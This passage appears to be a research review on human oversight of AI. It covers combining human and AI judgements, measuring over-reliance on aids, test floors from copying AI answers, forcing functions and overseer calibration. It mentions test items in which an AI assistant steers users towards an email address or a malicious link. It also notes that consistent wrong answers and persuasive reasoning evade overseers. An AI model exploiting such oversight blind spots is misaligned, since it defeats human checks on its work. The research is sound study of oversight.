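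The problem was worst in the three sets about deception, where people and the model judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The model was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. But people and the model often made different mistakes. In one set, the items that only people got right involved social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while those that only the model got right involved technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as educational material. An organisation could try sending cases to people by type of threat instead of by confidence, but Xu and colleagues noticed this pattern afterwards and have not tested such a rule.

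They also tried giving people help on the items where the AI was unsure. One group saw the AI's two likeliest answers, with a short explanation of each. Average individual accuracy on the 122 test items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The improvement was largest where the AI had been right:

| Items | People unaided | People who saw two answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
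| AI's main answer wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points, not significant |

About two thirds of the additional right answers therefore came from items that the AI would have got right alone. When the AI's main answer was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. The suggestions were most useful when people could check them easily, for instance when an answer pointed to the relevant part of a long story. On tedious questions, people tended to accept a wrong suggestion to save work.

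Another group received each question split into about nine smaller ones and answered the ones the AI was unsure about. This helped with questions that required looking up several separate facts, but splitting failed on every test item about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The assisting AI split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none of which asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

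Some features of the experiment make its comparisons less certain. Xu and colleagues recruited a separate group for each condition, so the groups may have differed in more than the help they received. The unaided people could use the internet and other AI tools, provided they did not rely on them entirely, so their scores may overstate what people can do alone. The participants were not chosen for expertise, and experts might have found more of the AI's mistakes on the science questions.

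The results may also be out of date, because much stronger models than GPT-5-mini have since appeared. GPT-5-mini answered only 19.3% of the items from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A stronger model would probably leave fewer mistakes for non-experts to correct, so the 8.9% may now be lower. But it could also make different mistakes or estimate its own uncertainty better, which would make hybridisation easier. Finding out would require a new test with a current model.

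### Separating the person's share from the tool's

Testing people alone only partly separates their skill from the aid's. Where Riedl and Weidmann could measure solo ability most precisely, its correlation with ability when working with an AI was 0.64, so a test without the aid would rank aided overseers only roughly.

Peh and colleagues start from what someone could score without using any skill. They define a "cheap strategy" as a way of answering that takes little effort and uses none of the ability under test, such as sending the AI's reply unchanged, giving the AI the task in pieces, or making mechanical edits to its answer. The AI floor of a test item, *c*, is the success rate of the best cheap strategy on that item.

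Let *F* be the chance that a person can do the human part of the item. If people who can do it always pass, and people who cannot fall back on the cheap strategy, then the chance of passing is

P = F + (1 − F)c = c + (1 − c)F.

For example, if a person can do the human part of 60% of items and the floor is 50%, they will pass 80%. Test designers use a formula of the same form for guessing in multiple-choice exams. The number of options limits how often guessing works in an exam, whereas a floor can be anywhere from 0, where copying never works, to 1, where everybody passes.

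A high floor makes an item a poor measure of skill, because many people pass without having any. Test designers express this as a loss of information, where more information means a more precise estimate of someone's ability. If θ is the person's ability, the information from an item is

(slope of P as θ changes)² / [P(1 − P)].

With a floor, the slope of P is (1 − c) times the slope of F, and 1 − P is (1 − c)(1 − F). Substituting these and dividing by the information from the same item without a floor leaves

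share of information kept = (1 − c)F / P.

An item's difficulty is the level of ability at which F is one half. At that point, P is (1 + c)/2, so the share kept is

(1 − c) / (1 + c).

The test needs the inverse of this many times as many items to be equally precise:

| AI floor | Information kept | Items needed, compared with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.2 times |
| 25% | 60% | 1.7 times |
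| 50% | 33% | 3 times |
| 90% | 5% | 19 times |

The loss is greater for weaker candidates. With a floor of one half, an item keeps only 9% of its information about someone who succeeds at the human part one time in ten.

For an overseer who gives yes-or-no verdicts, the easiest strategy is to accept whatever the aid concludes. If the aid is right on 90% of a random sample of real work, this strategy scores 90%, so the test mostly measures the aid. If the test includes only cases where the aid is wrong, an overseer can score 100% by reversing every verdict. If the aid is wrong on half the cases, both strategies score 50%. A tester can further lower the score that overseers can get without checking the work by asking them to locate each error and explain why it is one.

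The formula also assumes that nobody scores below the floor. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73% and people using it scored 69%. Solving for F gives (0.69 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about −15%, but a probability can't be negative. People must have rejected some of the AI's right answers. Peh and colleagues acknowledge that real candidates mix strategies and sometimes fail tasks they could do. A tester should therefore also count how many of the aid's wrong verdicts the person corrects and how many of its right ones the person rejects.

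Test designers can estimate a floor before anyone takes the test, whereas they estimate the success rate of guessing from candidates' answers. Peh and colleagues run the AI on the task repeatedly, mark its answers as they would a candidate's, and revise or reject items that it passes. In about 700 such runs with a commercial model in October 2026, several familiar ways of making a task harder had no effect on the model. For example, it detected conflicting figures in the material in 10 of 10 runs, and it corrected every error in a draft when it had the source to compare with. An item that requires a person to check a draft against its source may therefore measure only whether they asked the AI to do it.

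A few runs can only loosely limit the estimate of an AI's success rate. If an AI fails an item five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%. The simulation also has to include the strongest low-effort strategy, not just the most obvious one. Of 16 questions, ten seemed safe when the simulated candidate copied the AI's answer, but only three of those stayed safe in every condition when Peh and colleagues tried the strongest strategies they could construct.

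The tester has to repeat the simulation after every change of model, because a new model may no longer make the mistake that an item depended on. Even a small change to the wording can affect how often the model makes the mistake. In nine out of ten runs of one item, the model kept a fault that a careful person would have removed. After Peh and colleagues added six facts to the material, which made no difference to the human task, the model kept the fault in only four out of ten runs. Some items are more durable because they depend on information that arrives after the candidate has consulted the AI, although a candidate may still get around this by passing each new message on to the AI.

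If the tester cannot prevent copying, they can turn the AI off and question people about their own work. For five of the 16 questions, this check was the only way to tell skilled candidates from copiers. In oversight, the tester could lock the verdict, hide the aid, and ask which piece of evidence decided the matter or what would have changed the overseer's mind. An overseer who accepted the aid's verdict without reading its reasoning should struggle to answer, but one who read the reasoning and believed it might answer well even if the verdict was wrong. The tester therefore still needs to count the errors the overseer caught.

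So far, the evidence for these remedies comes from simulations with a single model. In one simulation, Peh and colleagues graded 155 attempts by simulated copiers, and only one passed. They have not yet tested real people who try to copy, and their institute is developing the test as a commercial product.

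## Measuring whether overseers lean on the aid too much or too little

An overseer over-relies on an aid by following it when it is wrong, and under-relies on it by ignoring it when it is right. Testers need to count these errors separately to know whether to make overseers more sceptical or more trusting.

Engineers and psychologists studied this problem long before language models. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". Lee and See argued in 2004 that people rely on a system appropriately when their trust in it matches what it can do. One cause of misuse is automation bias, which Recchia and colleagues describe as a tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to information that contradicts it.

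Asking overseers how much they trust an aid is a poor way to measure how much they rely on it, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. A customer might distrust a bank's adviser but still take the advice because it seems the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI tended to follow its advice more, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

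### Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice

The obvious way to measure reliance is to count how often people end up right when the advice is right, and wrong when the advice is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this count includes cases where the AI merely confirmed what the person already thought. They ask people to answer each question, see the advice, and answer again. They then look only at the cases where the first answer and the advice differed:

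relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the right advice / cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept the right answer / cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong

Take an invented test of 100 yes-or-no cases:

| First answer and advice | Cases | What the person does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
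| Both right | 30 | Keeps the answer | 30 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 40 | Switches on 30 | 30 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 20 | Holds firm on 8 | 8 |

Relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. The advice raises the person's accuracy from 50% to 68%, but the AI alone scores 70%. Compared with always following the AI, the person gains 8 cases by keeping correct answers when the AI is wrong and loses 10 by rejecting correct advice. Three more correct decisions of either kind would put the person ahead of the AI.

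The simpler count overstates over-reliance. It gives a rate of 73%, because the person ends up wrong on 22 of the 30 cases where the AI is wrong. The person was already wrong on 10 of those 22 before seeing the advice, so the advice did harm on only 12.

A tester needs both measures to find out whether a person can tell right advice from wrong. Anyone who switches at random gets two scores that add up to about 1. Someone who switched on a random 75% of disagreements, for instance, would score about 0.75 on the first measure and 0.25 on the second. The person in the example switched on 75% of disagreements when the AI was right and 60% when it was wrong, which gives scores of 0.75 and 0.40. These add up to 1.15, so this person has some ability to recognise bad advice, but not much.

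The same check changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and showed half the participants the words that had most influenced the AI's classification.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
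| Gave way to wrong advice | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| Accuracy before and after advice | 55.5%, 53.9% | 53.9%, 56.3% |

The first group gave way to wrong advice almost as often as it accepted right advice, so people seem mostly to have kept their first answers whatever the AI advised. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the group's high rate of resistance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Highlighting the words widened the gap between accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice from 1.5 to about 8 points, but each rate has a standard error of about three points, so the change could be due to chance. People also had little basis for judging the advice, because they could barely tell the reviews apart themselves and the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time.

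Other experiments have mostly found that explanations change how readily people follow advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to right advice more often when explanations included examples than when they didn't. But people who saw examples also resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, but the difference was not significant. The explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, to about the same degree whether it was right or wrong. Following the AI more often is enough to raise accuracy when the AI is usually right.

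Researchers have not settled on one way of counting. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the simpler count, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a scheme that also classifies cases where the person and the AI initially agree. Such cases can matter in oversight. For example, an overseer and an aid might both initially judge a piece of code to be sound, but the overseer might then notice a gap in the aid's reasoning. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases of initial agreement because they regard them as collaboration, not reliance.

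Relative self-reliance is hard to measure when the aid is good. If an aid is right on 95% of cases and a person is right on 80%, and their mistakes are independent, the person will be right and the aid wrong on only 4 cases in 100. Collecting 50 such cases would take about 1,250 judgements. A tester can reduce this number by including more of the aid's mistakes than would occur in real work, but overseers who notice how often the aid fails may become more suspicious of it than they would be at work.

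### How a first answer changes the result

Asking people to answer before they see the advice lets researchers see who switches, but it may also make people switch less, because they have already thought about the case and may want to stand by their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why so few of their participants accepted right advice. The problem affects most of the research, since Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments asked for a first answer.

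In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of shopping, people read customer reviews and an AI summary of them. The summary influenced their opinions more when they read it first, and often changed nothing when they had already read the reviews. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people gave less weight to advice that was further from their own first judgement, although in another study clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first.

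A test in which overseers answer before seeing the aid's verdict will therefore probably understate over-reliance in a workplace where the verdict is on the screen from the start, and it may exaggerate under-reliance. A tester can check this by randomly assigning overseers to three groups: one works alone, one sees the aid immediately, and one answers first and then sees the aid. Any difference between the final answers of the second and third groups shows how much answering first changed people's behaviour.

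The first two groups are also enough to measure over-reliance without asking anyone for a first answer. In the invented test, people working alone would be right on 30 of the 70 cases where the AI is right (43%) and on 20 of the 30 where it is wrong (67%). People with the aid would be right on 60 of the 70 (86%) and 8 of the 30 (27%). The comparison measures only the net effect on each kind of case, so it cannot identify which individuals changed their minds. Schemmer and colleagues also mention training a model on unaided answers to predict what each person would have said without the aid.

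Some overseers give a score or an estimate instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Researchers then often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Weight of advice measures how far an overseer moves from their first estimate towards the aid's. An overseer who rates a report at 40 out of 100, sees the aid's rating of 80 and settles on 60 has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, the average was 0.51. People moved towards the AI's suggestion whether it would improve their estimate or make it worse, and this tendency appeared to be stronger under time pressure. A weight of 0.5 can be too high or too low depending on the quality of the advice, so the tester has to calculate it separately for good and bad advice.

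### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Jain and colleagues compared separate groups of raters, so they did not need first answers. They began with unaided ratings of all 1,918 sentences, from 475 people, and ran the fact-checking AI 50 times on each sentence. For hybridisation, they accepted the AI's verdict when more than 62% of the usable runs agreed, and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time.

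The researchers then asked whether an aid that was worse than the raters on these sentences could still help them. They divided raters into ten separate groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the AI. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, such as search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts or its stated confidence. The last group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The researchers warned all the aided groups that the AI could be wrong.

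Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy over working alone. Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's own verdict was right helps to explain why:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

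(The last figure follows from the others in its row.) Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right but lost most of that gain when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence gained less and had no detectable loss. Adding the AI's confidence to the reasoning and verdicts did not remove the over-reliance. A verdict caused significant over-reliance when shown with a confidence level, but not when shown alone. Search results alone and opposing arguments made no significant difference in either column, so raters may have ignored them. The opposing arguments were also twice as long as any other display.

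The advantage of evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. Even if none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance. A loss of a few percentage points on the sentences the AI got wrong could also have gone undetected.

The last column is also difficult to interpret because raters who saw only evidence never saw the AI's wrong verdict, and the evidence may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted sentences by the final verdict, not by whether each piece of information was correct. To find out whether overseers rely too much on evidence, a tester would need cases in which the quotations are misleading, for instance because the aid left out the one that matters.

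The researchers next collected more ratings with the evidence display, so that they could take a majority vote on each of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave the best result:

| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on the 280 | 89.3% |
| AI, with evidence-aided people on the 280 | 91.3% |

Both combinations beat the AI alone. However, Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new sentences. Practice may also explain part of the difference between the last two rows, because the unaided ratings came from the first round, while anyone from the earlier rounds could join the evidence group.

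A later wave of experiments supports that suspicion. By then the raters had more fact-checking experience, and on the 280 sentences they were right 74.1% of the time without help. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the full display, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less than those working alone. When the AI judged the other sentences, the combined accuracy was 90.3% with unaided people, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full display.

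An aid that helps beginners can therefore hold back the same people once they improve. An organisation that tested only new recruits would have adopted the evidence display for a benefit that later disappeared. The exact figures may not apply to a current model, which would probably make fewer mistakes.

The researchers also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. Among unaided raters, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. It did not significantly reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Raters offered the bonus were apparently willing to work harder, but still accepted wrong verdicts when shown persuasive reasoning for them.

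### Looking for evidence after seeing an answer

The best display in Jain and colleagues' experiments withheld the aid's verdict. But an overseer has to see the output under review, which is itself an AI's opinion about what is right. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on what happens when people know the AI's answer before they investigate it. They were concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

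In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI's initial answer was right on three of the four questions. Participants said how likely they thought each answer was to be right, questioned the AI in an open conversation, and then gave their final view. Half of them first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

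Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but always accepting the AI's initial answers would have scored 75%. The two arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. They helped people on the questions the AI had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Participants moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong, so they were not following it blindly. To see how participants caught its mistakes, Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the AI first gave a wrong one. In 20 of them, the AI changed its position and argued for the right answer. In another 40, the participant got the AI to contradict itself, or pieced together the right answer from what it said. An overseer who depends on contradictions will catch fewer mistakes from an AI whose wrong answers are consistent.

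The second experiment gave people more time and internet access. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. Participants first estimated which answer was right. They then read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that it was usually but not always correct, and estimated again. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of questions they might look into.

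GPT-4's list of suggestions did not help. People who had it answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for people without it. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The quality of the suggestions may be part of the reason, since experts thought only about 40% of them would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

More worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching online, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when they earned an extra $15 for most questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues think people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of GPT-4's explanation.

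One of their sample questions shows how that could happen. Participants must choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differ in a single word. GPT-4's explanation also translates the words the options share, and two of its suggested questions are for checking them. A participant who checks them may confirm much of the explanation without learning anything about which option is right. Overseers could therefore be trained to ask, before each search, what result would count against the AI's answer.

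The experiment does not establish that seeing GPT-4's answer made people less accurate. A separate group of ten people researched the questions without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, but two others scored 50.0% and 58.3%. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and it is too small for a firm comparison.

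Recchia and colleagues point out that an AI's answer can influence overseers who never read it. Someone deciding whether a model is safe can easily guess that the model's answer will be yes, and may expect that answer to be right because the model usually is. To test an oversight method fairly, they recommend comparing overseers who use it with people who see only the AI's preferred answer and its argument. If the overseers do no better than that group, the method has not helped them catch mistakes.

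### Making overseers think before they accept

Hospitals and airlines use checklists and enforced pauses, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, to stop experienced people from acting on a first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these functions with an AI adviser. One required people to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

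The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. The researchers compared the three devices with two ordinary displays, which showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and with no AI at all.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing functions |
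|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on the pictures the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy also rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the pictures, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. The shortfall implies that people lost about five points on the pictures the AI got right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise describes the experiment as reducing reliance on correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones.

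Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose that, after deciding first, the person in the invented test holds firm on 12 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, instead of 8, but switches on only 24 of the 40 where it is right, instead of 30. Relative self-reliance rises from 0.40 to 0.60, relative AI reliance falls from 0.75 to 0.60, and accuracy falls from 68% to 66%. The change prevents four mistakes and causes six, so it is worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice is more than one and a half times as harmful as refusing right advice. That could easily be true if the aid's mistakes were mostly dangerous flaws it had overlooked.

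Overseers who decide before getting any help have to examine every case fully, so the aid can improve the verdict but cannot shorten the work. Less demanding displays can also slow overseers down. Jain and colleagues found that raters were slower with every form of help tested than when working alone, and slowest with search results that lacked selected quotations. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between their three devices, so a short delay may work as well as a full first answer, although the experiment was too small to show that they are equally good.

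People also tend to dislike the designs that protect them from the AI's mistakes. In the meal experiment, participants who trusted and liked a design more did worse on the pictures the AI got wrong. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that professionals such as doctors may put up with extra effort where the stakes are high, but most users abandon systems that require it. An organisation should therefore not choose between aids by asking overseers which they prefer.

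An organization also can't assume that forcing functions will work on its own staff. They helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased or mistaken AI recommendations. This research rarely tests professionals. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used members of the public or online workers, often on tasks they had no reason to know about.

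A different remedy is to make checking easier. Many people accept an AI's answer because working out their own would take too much effort for too little reward. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A fact-checking aid might therefore show each quotation in its original context, so that an overseer can quickly see whether it supports the claim. A tester can judge whether such a change has worked by timing the checks and counting how often overseers reject wrong advice and accept right advice.

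## Checking whether overseers know when they are likely to be wrong

Overseers will accept some wrong advice however well designed the aid is, but they can limit the harm if they know which of their verdicts are doubtful. An organisation can ask overseers how confident they are and send the doubtful cases to an expert or a second reviewer. It can also give doubtful ratings less weight when it pools several people's ratings or trains a model on them. Both uses depend on overseers being less confident when they are wrong, so a tester has to check whether this is the case.

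### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

The simplest method is to ask for a percentage with every verdict: how likely is it that this verdict is right? Calibration is the match between these percentages and actual accuracy. An overseer is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the verdicts they hold at 80% are right. Resolution is the extent to which an overseer gives higher confidence to verdicts that prove right than to verdicts that prove wrong. The Brier score reflects both, along with accuracy:

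Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)².

The outcome is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose Ruth, Tom and Helen each judge 100 cases and get 70 right:

| Overseer | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% on every case | 0.25 |
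| Tom | 70% on every case | 0.21 |
| Helen | 90% on 50 cases (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0.17 |

If *a* is an overseer's accuracy, the score breaks down as

Brier score = a(1 − a) + calibration error − resolution.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the accuracy at that level. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy. All three overseers start from 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Ruth's confidence is 20 points too high at every level, which adds a calibration error of 0.04. Helen's accuracy at each level is 20 points above or below her overall accuracy, which subtracts a resolution of 0.04.

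Tom is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which cases to escalate. If an expert who is always right has time to review 50 cases, Tom has to choose them at random, which corrects about 15 of his 30 mistakes and raises his accuracy to 85%. Helen sends the 50 cases she was unsure about, which corrects 25 mistakes and raises her accuracy to 95%.

People can make better decisions when an adviser's confidence has higher resolution, meaning that it better separates the adviser's right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this with 110 people, holding an AI adviser's accuracy at 66% and varying the resolution of its confidence. After advice, people were right 67% of the time when the adviser's confidence carried no information and 78% when it separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. People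 also reached 78% with an adviser that was right only 55% of the time but whose confidence was equally informative. The adviser was an AI, but people who act on a human overseer's verdicts could benefit in the same way.

Many researchers report two other measures. Expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which verdicts are right, and an AUC of 1 means it separates right verdicts from wrong ones perfectly. Ruth and Tom both have an AUC of 0.5, and Helen's is 0.74.

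The Brier score alone can be misleading when a tester compares overseers with and without an aid. If an aid made Tom right on 85 of 100 cases and he said 85% every time, his score would improve from 0.21 to about 0.13, but he still could not say which cases to escalate. Small tests can also make well-calibrated people look badly calibrated by chance. Someone whose 70% verdicts are right 70% of the time in the long run will appear off by about 11 percentage points, on average, in a test of ten such verdicts, and by about 4 points in a test of 100.

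### Confident mistakes with a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, tested whether programmers' confidence fell when they missed a defect. Each of the 36 participants used an AI coding agent on six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, visibly failed the automatic checks on another, and on the third contained a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement.

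In one task, the program had to subtract refunds from each gym member's bill, but the agent's code ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. In 43 of them, the participant handed in code that still contained the defect, and in 34 of these the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5. An organisation that escalated everything rated 3 or below would therefore have caught only nine of the 43 failures. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect (4.30 in the first round and 4.22 in the second) than when they had not (4.12 and 3.94). The success rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, but average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 on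 every task.

Most of the participants who failed had checked something beyond the compulsory tests, which may be why they felt confident:

| Where the 43 failed attempts went wrong | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Investigated a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
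| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The time participants took was a better guide to whether they had succeeded than their confidence was. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so the difference overstates how much longer the successful participants spent checking. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) also found a difference, though a smaller one, in a task with nothing to repair. Its 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what a program's result must satisfy. They took 123 seconds on average when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 when they accepted one. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, with confidence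 of about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

A recent visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This evidence is weak because the second group had only six people and the two groups had partly different tasks. Over the whole experiment, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

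Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had performed. They then resolved 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, mainly because they targeted their checks and interpreted the results better. Their average confidence hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. The gap between confidence and success narrowed only because success rose, and participants remained highly confident in the code they got wrong. The scale also limits what the experiment can establish about calibration, since a rating of 4 does not correspond to any particular probability.

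Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more useful. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect but not the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were not useful for comparing people, because those who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than others. An organisation could still ask overseers whether they checked a case more or less carefully than usual.

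The researchers recorded participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart rate and breathing with a watch, but these measurements added little. Eye movements differed between successful and unsuccessful attempts overall, but most of these differences disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared attempts by the same person. Heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish successful attempts from unsuccessful ones. Pauses in typing were more informative. Participants who resolved a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for participants who failed to resolve one. The successful participants may have been reading or thinking, so a manager who judged overseers by their visible activity could penalise the careful ones.

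The experiment was small, and its participants were aged 19 to 35 and mostly of intermediate skill. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners 17%, but the beginners were not correspondingly less confident. The set-up also differed from formal oversight in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Participants were directing the agent and finishing a product, whereas an overseer usually reviews someone else's work and decides whether to approve it. At least one participant thought the stakes were too low to justify much effort, and a professional with responsibility for the outcome might check more. But the agent's code was faulty on two tasks in three, so participants had far more reminders to be careful than someone reviewing mostly sound work.

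### How AI help changes self-assessment

An AI tool can improve people's work without helping them judge how good that work is. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 452 people 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test. About half had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. Participants rated their confidence in every answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

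| | With ChatGPT | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| AUC of confidence ratings | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by more than a third. Their confidence rose along with their scores, so they overestimated themselves by as much as before, and they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The table shows no sign that ChatGPT made self-assessment worse either.

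People may have overestimated their scores partly because they thought too highly of the tool. In an earlier round with 246 people, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved about 17 or 18 of the problems, but it averaged 13.65. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their own scores slightly more, so an organisation should not assume that staff who know about AI are better judges of their work with it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests another reason. Novices can normally get some idea of their ability from how their essays read, but with AI help a novice's essay can read like an expert's and no longer gives them that clue.

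Overseers also have to judge how much to trust an AI's answer, and its explanation may be their only guide. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the models' own confidence, meaning the probability a model assigned to its answer. Users do not normally see this probability. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so less well, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60.

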